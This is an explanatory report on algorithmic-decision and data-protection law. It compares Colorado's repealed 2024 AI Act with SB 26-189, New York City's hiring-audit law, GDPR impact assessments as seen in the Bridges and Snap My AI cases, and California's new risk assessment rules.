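Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines. On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung barred the attorney general from starting any investigation or other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet filed that request. The order does not address whether xAI's claims are correct.

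Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate gave final approval 34–1 on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House had voted 57–6 in favour.

In practice, Colorado replaced the 2024 Act before implementing it, as lawyers generally say. However, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), most of the new law, including the repeal of the old text, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. On a literal reading, the 2024 duties therefore applied from 30 June 2026 until the end of the year, but the court order stopped the attorney general from enforcing them, and nobody else had the power to enforce them.

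In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal on state AI laws still singled out the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" in Colorado's old Act, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### The lawsuit and the rules in December 2026

*xAI v. Weiser* is open but on hold. The only entry after April in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, which runs to mid-November, is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI must request its injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules.

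The April order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the same legislative session, so it limits enforcement of SB 26-189. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI files on 12 January, and the court rules on 1 April, the attorney general could act only on violations after 15 April. If xAI never files, the order has no obvious end date, and the state would presumably ask the court to lift it.

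The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. His office filed a first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on 11 August. It planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but did not publish it until 6 October. The public hearing was on 26 October, which left about two months to finish the rules.

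The clause that sets the law's starting date does not make it conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, though Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes it that way. Late rules would therefore probably leave companies with duties in force and little guidance on how to meet them.

### What changed, duty by duty

The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. This can include a simple scoring formula as well as AI. The main duties apply if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The law covers consequential decisions in much the same areas as the 2024 law, but no longer includes legal services.

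| Matter | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None of its own; existing discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's work in advance | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | None |
| Risks that the developer discloses | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Developer's evaluation | Must describe it to deployers | No express duty |
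| Discrimination discovered after launch | Notify the attorney general within 90 days | No notification |
| Change that makes someone a developer | One that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination | One that materially changes the use |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction, appeal | The system's role, correction, human review |
| Deployers with under 50 employees | Could skip the programme and assessment | Same duties as larger ones |

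Developers must still give deployers documents covering the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. A developer that withholds information the deployer needs must now say so. The 2024 law required developers to supply the information deployers needed for an impact assessment, but developers must now supply what deployers need to write their notices, such as the version number and the sources of personal data.

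Without the words "reasonably foreseeable," the disclosure duty covers only limitations the vendor knows about, so a vendor that tests less has less to disclose. In the earlier example, a résumé-ranking tool let employers set a maximum deduction for long career gaps, which shut out 115 of one company's 250 female applicants. The vendor would have to tell its customers about this effect if it had tested the setting, but would have nothing to disclose if it hadn't, however obvious the risk would have been to a careful vendor.

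The careful-party standard still applies to updates. A developer must notify deployers of an update that it "knows or reasonably should know" is likely to affect the system's outputs materially. It therefore has to anticipate what a new version will change, but not what harm the original version could do. The attorney general's rules could narrow this gap by specifying what counts as a known limitation, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins listed among the open questions about the draft.

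The new test for modifications has a similar effect. If the company retrained the tool on data about its mostly male dispatchers and the tool began to favour men, the 2024 Act would have made the company a developer. Under the 2026 law it would probably remain a deployer, because it would still use the tool to rank applicants. The vendor's documents would then describe a model that the company no longer used, and it is unclear whether either party would have to write new ones.

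The law excludes a general-purpose chatbot if its terms forbid use in consequential decisions and nobody contracts, markets, configures or intends it for that use. Because the exclusion depends on what any "person" intends, an employer that sets up a chatbot to rank résumés probably can't rely on the exclusion. The employer would then have to give applicants the same notices as any other deployer. The chatbot's developer wouldn't have to give the employer any documents, because developers have disclosure duties only for uses they offered.

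### What a rejected applicant receives

Before using a system that materially influences a decision, the deployer must tell people about it, though a prominent public notice or link is enough. Within 30 days after an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types of data the system used.

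The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the law, the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

These rights would have done little about the résumé tool. The company rejected 345 of its 450 applicants, and 135 of those rejected had long career gaps. If 5% of those rejected, about 17 people, asked for a human review, around seven of them would have long gaps. An attentive reviewer might give some of the seven an interview, but the law does not require the company to look for a pattern or reopen the other 128 cases. The right to correction would not help either, because the gaps are real and the right does not cover scores, predictions or opinions.

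The notice is also weaker than its predecessor because the law does not expressly require it to include the main reasons for the decision. Unless the rules require more, a deployer could arguably comply by writing, "We did not select you for interview, and a ranking tool helped us compare applicants." An applicant who read this would not learn about the deduction.

### How the law divides liability

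The new law contains two kinds of liability. Section 6-1-1706 covers breaches of the law's own duties, such as a missing notice. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a company can cure the violation, he must normally give it 60 days to do so, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. Starting in January 2028, he must also report each year how many actions he has brought and how many cure periods he has offered. The right to cure and the reporting duty both end in 2030.

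Section 6-1-1707 covers lawsuits that affected people can bring for unlawful discrimination under existing state law. It requires courts to divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 30% at fault for offering a dangerous setting and the employer 70% at fault for choosing it and never checking the results. The vendor would owe $30,000 and the employer $70,000.

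The section does not create joint and several liability, so the applicant could collect the full sum from either party only where existing law already allowed it. If existing law did not, and the vendor had gone out of business, she would lose $30,000.

A developer is liable under the section only if two conditions hold:

- the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for;
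- the system materially influenced the decision that broke the law.

The résumé vendor built and documented the maximum setting, so it could not avoid liability by blaming the employer for choosing it. If the employer instead used the scores to decide whom to lay off, and the vendor had never offered the tool for that, the vendor would not be liable under this section. Any one of the listed links satisfies the first condition, so a vendor whose advertisements promote a use probably could not avoid liability by forbidding that use in its manual.

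But the exemption does not depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. A vendor might know that customers often use hiring scores for layoffs and still avoid liability under the section, as long as it had not offered or supported that use. The exemption also does not expressly require the vendor to have met its disclosure duties. The law preserves liability under other state laws, so a claimant might bring a product liability claim, for instance.

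The section also voids any contract term that shifts the cost of a party's own discrimination to the other party. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every customer to reimburse it, however the court divided the fault. The rule does not apply to uses that the developer did not offer, if the developer met its disclosure duties. Both parties can still buy insurance.

These rules preserve some incentive to assess risk. An employer that asked the vendor for test results by sex and was refused would have good evidence that the vendor was more at fault. A vendor that had warned against the maximum setting could likewise show that the employer was more at fault. A disparate impact claim also doesn't require proof of intent, so ignorance is not a reliable defence for either.

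The incentive works only if companies expect someone to sue. The notice makes it easier for applicants to sue, because they can ask which tool the employer used, and applicants rejected by different employers could discover that the same vendor was involved. They would still need the selection rates, which companies no longer have to calculate or publish. Liability can compensate the women the tool shut out, but it does not require anyone to test the tool on last year's applicants before using it.

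### Cost, vagueness and free speech

Businesses objected to the cost of the 2024 Act and now object to the cost of its replacement. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw points out that the statement isn't binding and doesn't define the phrase. Technology and banking groups also complained of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

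The request for more time is reasonable, since companies could hardly design a disclosure process around rules they had not seen. The April court order gives them some of that time, but it is uncertain how long the order will last.

The objection about cost is harder to judge because the department has published no figures. The quantitative analysis the Chamber wants would be useful if it covered both the hours companies spend on notices and the cost to qualified people of losing jobs and loans. The hours are fairly easy to count, but the legislature removed the assessments that could have supported an estimate of the cost to those people.

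The legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for work on the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. The law covers hiring, lending, housing and most of the other decisions in the 2024 Act. The department can also use its existing staff, but it is unlikely to find many violations that nobody has complained about.

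Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that Colorado's 2026 law has no exemption based on size and also covers non-profits. California's new rules, by contrast, leave out many smaller businesses. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could already skip Colorado's impact assessment, so its repeal mainly saves money for larger companies. The burden on small firms is therefore a weak argument for removing assessments altogether, since the legislature could have widened the exemption instead.

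Critics also found the 2024 Act too vague, because a company could not know in advance how much testing amounted to "reasonable care" or how large a difference between groups would make an outcome unlawful. Courts routinely apply the reasonable care standard in negligence cases, and the uncertainty about group differences comes from discrimination law, which still applies. The attorney general could have clarified both points in rules, but never wrote them.

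The new law shifts the uncertainty to whether a company has any duties at all. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. A recruiter who interviews the top ten candidates in a ranking might sincerely say that she would have picked the same people anyway. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the first draft of the rules proposed detailed standards for material influence. The October draft includes a presumption of material influence, which the Chamber wants to narrow.

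xAI's free speech claim has most force against duties that affect what a general-purpose model writes. The company argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the Act would have made it change its training data and system prompts. Applied to a credit score or a résumé ranking, the argument is weaker. A bank that acts on a score is refusing a loan, and the government has long regulated how banks do that. Still, the 2024 Act required companies to write and publish statements about discrimination, and a court might have treated some of those as compelled speech. The 2026 law leaves less to attack, because its disclosures are mostly factual.

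In its equal protection argument, the Justice Department objects to mitigation on the ground that a deployer required to watch for disparities and correct them will end up adjusting its system by race or sex. The argument would be strong if a company raised every woman's score by five points to close a disparity. It does not fit the résumé tool, where the sensible remedy was to remove the deduction for everyone, which would also have helped the 20 men with long gaps in their résumés. The company would have needed to compare men and women to find the problem, but it could have fixed it without treating them differently. The Act's exemption for uses that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" was easier for xAI and the department to challenge, and the legislature could have deleted it without changing the assessment requirements.

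The new law, however, imposes no duty to look for harm before it happens. In October, EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Rules can add detail to the required disclosures, but they can hardly restore an impact assessment that the legislature deliberately left out. The objections about cost and vagueness supported a shorter assessment, clearer metrics and more time, but not letting a company use a hiring tool without ever checking whom it rejects.

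### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City offers some evidence of what happens when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly independent bias audit of an automated hiring or promotion tool, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

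An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside other factors can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone about this conclusion or the reasons for it.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) examined the early results in *Null Compliance*. Student investigators, 155 in all, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with nothing on its website might have no such tool, have decided its tool was outside the definition, or have ignored the rules. They called this "null compliance".

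Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the four-fifths rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to it, or to stop using the tool. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

The study covers only the law's first months, and employers might have improved as they learned the rules. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), gives little sign that the city was checking. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, received just two complaints about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance,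 while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The department generally agreed with the comptroller's recommendations, which included better handling of complaints and more active enforcement. These changes should help with employers who plainly use a covered tool and publish nothing, but they won't do much about employers who have decided the law doesn't cover them, unless investigators can find out how recruiters use the scores.

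Colorado's definition is wider than New York's because an output only has to be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome. The law also lets the attorney general adopt presumptions. If the final rules presumed that any ranking or score an employer uses in hiring is a material influence, the employer would have to show otherwise and could not just stay silent. The rules could also require a company that decides it is not covered to document why, as the EU AI Act requires of developers who claim an exception. An investigator could then check that record against what the company's recruiters do.

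## Data protection impact assessments under the GDPR

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation does with data, including collecting, scoring and storing it. The GDPR does not mention AI, but an employer in the EU that ranks job applicants by computer must first assess the risks to them. The UK kept these rules after it left the EU.

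The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive under which organisations had to notify regulators of most processing, and regulators checked the riskiest kinds beforehand. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) explains that organisations now do this checking themselves. Brazil and some US states have since adopted versions of this duty.

### When an organisation needs a DPIA

Article 35(3) names three situations that always require a DPIA:

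- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of sensitive data, such as health or biometric data;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place.

Credit scoring falls under the first of these. It probably still does when a loan officer makes the final decision, because Article 35 does not require the whole decision to be automatic.

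In other cases the organisation must judge whether the risk is likely to be high. EU regulators adopted nine criteria for this in 2017: scoring people, automated decisions with significant effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale, combining datasets, data about vulnerable people, innovative technology, and processing that can keep people from using a right or a service. Processing that meets two of them usually needs a DPIA. The supermarket chain that sifts job applications with AI meets at least the first two, so it probably needs a DPIA even though the EU AI Act does not require it to assess the impact on fundamental rights.

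Each national regulator must also publish a list of processing that needs a DPIA, and may publish a list of processing that does not. The lists differ from one regulator to another. In September 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued 22 opinions on draft lists, asking some regulators to add items and others to remove them.

### What it has to contain

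Article 35(7) sets four minimum contents:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures that the organisation plans to take against those risks.

The second item has no equivalent in Article 9 or Article 27 of the EU AI Act. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to consider whether they could reasonably achieve the same result in another way. A university that wants to film students at home during exams would therefore have to explain why it can't hold the exams in a hall.

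If the organisation has a data protection officer, an employee or contractor who advises on data protection and checks compliance, it must ask for that person's advice on the DPIA but does not have to follow it. It must also seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". This is weaker than a duty to consult, but it goes further than Article 27 of the AI Act, which has no provision on consultation. The organisation must review the DPIA at least when the risk changes.

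The GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows one DPIA to cover several similar operations with similar high risks. It does not prescribe a format or scoring method. Most organisations rate likelihood and severity in words such as "low" or "high" and combine the two ratings.

### Consulting the regulator

If a DPIA shows that a high risk would remain after mitigation, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more in complex cases. An organisation that skips a required DPIA or consultation can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

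In practice, regulators decide whether Article 36 requires consultation by looking at the residual risk, meaning the risk left after mitigation. The article's wording is awkward because it requires consultation when processing would be high-risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", which literally means the risk before mitigation. On that reading, nearly every DPIA would go to the regulator, since an organisation only needs a DPIA if a high risk is likely.

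That reading keeps the number of consultations manageable, but it means that whether the regulator learns of a project depends on the organisation's own risk rating. A bank can launch its credit-scoring system the next day if it rates the residual risk as "medium", but if it rates the risk as "high", it has to send its analysis to the regulator and may have to wait up to fourteen weeks.

### Why the developer may owe no DPIA

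The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry out the DPIA. A processor, such as a cloud storage company, handles data on the controller's behalf and must help with the controller's DPIA, but does not have to carry out its own.

A bank that uses a credit-scoring system is the controller of its applicants' data. If the developer runs the system on its own servers under the bank's instructions, the developer is normally a processor. If the developer only sells the software and the bank runs it in-house, the developer is neither a controller nor a processor, because it does not process the applicants' data. It then has no duty under the GDPR to help with the bank's DPIA, although it knows the model better than the bank does. A recital encourages the makers of such products to take data protection into account, but does not oblige them to.

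A developer can be a controller for the data it uses to build a product. The exam-monitoring company that filmed 10,000 people in mock exams decided why and how to film them, so it may well have needed a DPIA for those recordings. That DPIA would have dealt with risks to the mock candidates, such as a leak of video from their bedrooms, but it would not have had to cover the risk that the finished software later wrongly flags a student for cheating in a real exam.

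This arrangement suits the problems that the GDPR's drafters mainly had in mind, such as an organisation keeping data too long or sharing it too widely, because the organisation that makes those choices can also change them. It is less suited to errors in a model, which the controller may be unable to find or correct.

### Live facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police ran into this difficulty with facial recognition software made by the Japanese company NEC. The force used it at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed passers-by, and the software converted each face into a set of measurements and compared them with those of people on a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If two faces were similar enough, the software alerted an officer, who compared the images before anyone approached the person. If a face did not match, the software deleted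 its measurements immediately. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police's facial recognition cameras had caught him twice, once in a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He challenged the force with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). One of the three concerned the DPIA that the force had to carry out under section 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, the law enforcement equivalent of Article 35.

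The DPIA explained how the system worked, set out how long the force kept each type of data, and stated that the force intended to process as many people as possible. It acknowledged that the public might find the technology intrusive and that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life, was relevant. It concluded that the force would comply with Article 8 if it used the system as described.

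Bridges's lawyers argued that the DPIA failed to recognise that the force was processing the data of people not on a watchlist, and ignored the rights to free expression and assembly. The Information Commissioner, who intervened in the case, added that it neglected false matches and possible racial and gender bias. The judges thought some of these criticisms unjustified and others outside the ground of appeal.

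The Court of Appeal found the DPIA deficient for a different reason, which was that it assumed the force was complying with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law". The court had already held that this interference was not, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anybody. The court held that, because of its mistaken assumption, the DPIA had inevitably failed to assess the risks to people's rights properly or to address the measures needed against them.

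This seems harsh on the force, because two High Court judges had made the same legal mistake. But a good assessment might have caught the practical side of the mistake without any ruling on Article 8. At the shopping street, one watchlist held 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. If the force had asked in its DPIA who could be put on a watchlist and who would decide, it would have noticed that officers faced few restrictions. Written limits on both would have been an obvious mitigation.

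### What the police did not know about the software

Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions may affect people of different races and sexes. That duty is separate from the DPIA, but the ruling is relevant to what a deployer must find out about a product it did not build.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist and expert for Bridges, explained that facial recognition can be less accurate for groups poorly represented in its training data. A manager from the supplier replied that the training data included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. The court held that the supplier's secrecy might be understandable but did not relieve the force of its own duty, which it could not delegate. The force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly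 or through an independent test, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The court did not decide whether the software was in fact biased.

The force did have some figures. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of use:

| | Alerts | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 (34%) | 124 (66%) |
| Women | 102 | 18 (18%) | 84 (82%) |

He saw no bias in them. The judges replied that the figures could not show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew how many men and women had walked past the cameras. If 100,000 people did and half were women, the software falsely flagged women less often than men (0.17% against 0.25%), but if only a quarter were women, it falsely flagged them twice as often as men (0.34% against 0.17%).

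The force couldn't recover the missing numbers because the system had deleted the data to protect people's privacy. Deleting the data also made it harder to detect another kind of harm, which is a good reason to test such a system on volunteers of known sex and ethnicity before using it.

The force argued that an officer checked every match. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded, noting that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that the force could not learn whether the software was biased by checking individual matches.

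The Court of Appeal (2020) declared that the force's use of facial recognition had been unlawful and its DPIA deficient. The parties had agreed that a declaration was a sufficient remedy, and the court made no order as to costs. It did not forbid the force from using the technology again once it had tighter rules and a better assessment.

### Snap's chatbot

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It finished its first DPIA for My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, on 24 February and launched the chatbot for paying subscribers on 27 February. All UK users got access on 19 April.

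In the weeks when only subscribers had access to the chatbot, about 35.5% of its daily UK users were children aged 13 to 17, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024).

Snap, not OpenAI, had to carry out the DPIA. The regulator found that Snap alone decided why and how to use the data, and that its processors included OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied advertisements for the chatbot's answers. Snap's British subsidiary was not a controller because the American parent had made all the main decisions.

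The ICO asked to see Snap's DPIA for My AI in spring 2023. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and handed it over only after a formal demand. The DPIA existed in four versions, and in October the ICO provisionally concluded that none of them met the requirements of Article 35. It proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had an adequate DPIA. Snap delivered a fifth version on 22 November.

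| Matter | First four versions, as the ICO provisionally saw them | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of data | Unclear how personal data served advertising | Step-by-step account of what goes to OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Sensitive data | Not clearly described, although users had revealed their ethnic origin and sexual orientation | Recognises that chats may include it |
| Number of users | Unspecified | Daily and monthly figures for the UK, the EU and the world |
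| Retention | Periods not clearly identified | A period for each type of data, such as 180 days for metadata |
| New technology | No analysis of how generative AI changes what people share | Comparison with search engines and other online services |
| Teenagers | No adequate measures against the greater risk to them | Separate analysis and specific measures |

The law firm Anthony Collins describes the risk assessment in Snap's early DPIA as a cursory table with no explanation of its ratings. The early versions of the DPIA also gave no reason why Snap had removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential information with the chatbot.

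The table in all four versions listed the residual risk to teenagers as "high" and "accepted". On its face, this meant that Snap should have consulted the regulator before launch. Snap replied that its staff had concluded in meetings that the risk was "medium", but someone had recorded it wrongly and nobody had noticed in three later versions. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement.

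The ICO accepted Snap's explanation but remarked that the error seemed inconsistent with the company's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous". The ICO may well have been right about what Snap believed. But either Snap knowingly accepted a high risk to children, or nobody read the most important line of the assessment closely enough to correct it in three months.

The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order. It found that the fifth DPIA met the requirements of Article 35, so an order was unnecessary. It made no final finding that the earlier versions had broken the law. In an accompanying statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market.

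### What makes an assessment adequate

The High Court held in Bridges that a controller must exercise reasonable judgement after reasonable enquiry, and that it fails this general test if its approach is "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking". The ICO cited the test in its Snap decision. The police DPIA in Bridges failed because it rested on a false premise about the law. The ICO's provisional view was that early versions of Snap's DPIA left out too much.

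A wrong legal premise is the harder fault to guard against because adding detail to the DPIA, as South Wales Police could have done, does not correct it. An organisation can partly protect itself by writing down the legal assumption its analysis depends on and what it would have to change if that assumption proved wrong.

Thin analysis is easier to correct, and the Snap case suggests that a regulator can secure a correction without a fine. The prospect of having to switch off a popular product in the UK was probably a strong incentive. The pressure may also have led Snap to change the product. In February 2024, Snap told the regulator that it had changed its privacy policy, its parental controls and the notice people see when they first open My AI.

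The ICO was careful not to endorse Snap's conclusions. For instance, Snap thought that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine, which is debatable, since many people confide in chatbots. The regulator took no view on whether Snap's belief was reasonable. It was satisfied that Snap had considered the matter and recorded its reasoning. An adequate DPIA is therefore evidence of a serious process, but only weak evidence that a system is safe for a fifteen-year-old.

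The correction also came late. Article 35 requires a DPIA before processing starts, but Snap did not have an adequate one until nearly nine months after launch. If the usual penalty for a poor DPIA is having to write a better one, a company racing its competitors may reasonably decide to launch first. Regulators do sometimes impose fines. Rijo reports that a regulator fined the football club FC Barcelona, which had rated 14 of 17 risks as low, under Article 35. But a large technology company may gain more from launching early than it risks losing to a fine.

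### Evidence on quality and publication

Two disputes are little evidence of what ordinary DPIAs are like, and the wider evidence is poor. Researchers have published many methods for privacy assessments but very few quantitative studies of whether the assessments reduce harm. Much of the qualitative research relies on interviews with privacy professionals, who know the process well but are not neutral judges of it.

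In February 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, surveyed those institutions on their use of DPIAs to collect lessons and good practice for its guidance (EDPS, 2020). Such a survey can show how institutions carried out DPIAs, but not which risks they missed.

DPIAs are hard for outsiders to study, mainly because the GDPR does not require anyone to publish them. Canada's federal departments must publish the results of their algorithmic impact assessments, so outsiders can at least read and compare those results. In Europe, outsiders mostly see a DPIA when an organisation volunteers it, a freedom of information request succeeds, or a dispute brings it to light. These DPIAs are probably unrepresentative, because organisations that volunteer them are likely to be prouder of their work than most, and disputes tend to involve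 the worst cases.

Some secrecy is reasonable because a full DPIA may describe security measures in ways that would help an attacker. Snap objected to disclosing internal links on this ground. Publishing a summary of the main risks, ratings and measures would avoid most of this problem. Regulators could also learn a good deal without publishing anything, because they have the power to demand DPIAs. For example, they could collect a random sample of DPIAs from banks and employers, and check a year later which of the complaints they received concerned harms that the DPIAs had listed.

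### The proposed changes and the common template

The European Commission has proposed making DPIAs more uniform. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a bill separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026, would have the EDPB draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, along with a template and a method. The EU-wide lists would replace the differing national ones. Lexgo, a legal news site, reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the idea but argued that the EDPB should control the result.

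The Commission also proposed changing the definition of personal data, a part of the bill that could have mattered more to developers. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) explains that information would not count as personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A developer that trained a model on records without names could then have argued more easily that the GDPR, including Article 35, did not apply to the training.

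EU governments rejected that change and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They agreed the position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that rates them on privacy. The Council and the Parliament still have to agree on a text, and Article 35 stays as it is until they do.

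The EDPB adopted a first version of a common template in March 2026, without waiting for the bill, and released it in April with a guide that explains the main concepts in simple language (EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026)). The template is voluntary, and the public could comment on it until 9 June (CADE's *The European Data Protection Board introduces template*). The EDPB does not appear to have issued a final version yet.

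In the draft EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), the controller names its processors and their subcontractors, and describes secondary uses of the data as well as the main purpose. These entries can make such facts harder to leave out, which would have helped with a product like My AI, where data passes through several companies. The template would not have helped South Wales Police, whose DPIA addressed Article 8 but reached the wrong conclusion.

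### How a DPIA differs from the AI-specific duties

| Duty | Harms that count | Who holds it | Whether a regulator sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIA, under the GDPR | Harm to people's rights and freedoms from the processing of personal data | Controller, often the deployer | If high risk remains, or on request |
| Risk management system, under Article 9 of the EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Developer | Usually only on request |
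| FRIA, under Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Harm to the people and groups whom the use is likely to affect | Some deployers | Normally yes |
| Impact assessment, under Colorado's repealed 2024 Act | Unlawful discrimination | Deployers, except most small ones | On request |

A DPIA covers risks to people's rights and freedoms, including privacy and the right not to suffer discrimination, so a bank should consider the risk of wrongful refusals as well as data leaks. The harm must come from the use of personal data, which excludes, for example, an AI system that controls a water supply. The risk assessment has to cover "data subjects", meaning the applicants. The bank has to consider people whose data it does not hold, such as an applicant's children, only when it describes its safeguards, which must take account of "other persons concerned".

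The GDPR covers far more deployers than the AI Act's FRIA duty, because private employers, shops and landlords are also controllers. But it places no matching duty on the developer. When South Wales Police could not learn what was in NEC's training data, the law did not excuse the force, nor did it require NEC to hand over the information. The AI Act's Article 9 and its rules on instructions for use are meant to fill that gap from December 2027. Until then, a deployer that wants test results from a seller has to negotiate for them.

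A deployer must notify the authority of every FRIA, but can start using the system without waiting for a response. Article 36 of the GDPR requires a controller to wait for the regulator's response, but only if the controller itself has concluded that the remaining risk is high. Comparing the two assessments would be a simple way to catch a deployer that describes a serious risk in one and rates it "medium" in the other, particularly as deployers may reuse parts of a DPIA in a FRIA. For a bank, however, the FRIA normally goes to the financial supervisor, while the data protection regulator is responsible for the DPIA, so the two authorities can make this comparison only if they share what they receive.

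## California's risk assessment rules for automated decisions

Since 1 January 2026, rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency have required businesses to carry out a risk assessment before six kinds of data processing, including automating important decisions about people, such as those on jobs and housing. The agency made the rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. The assessment is similar to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment.

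### Which businesses and activities need an assessment

The CCPA covers for-profit businesses that operate in California and either trade in personal data on a large scale or exceed a revenue threshold. *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance* (Pozza, Scott and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold at about $26.62 million a year. Public bodies and many non-profits are not covered, so a city welfare office or a state university has no duty under the CCPA to conduct a risk assessment.

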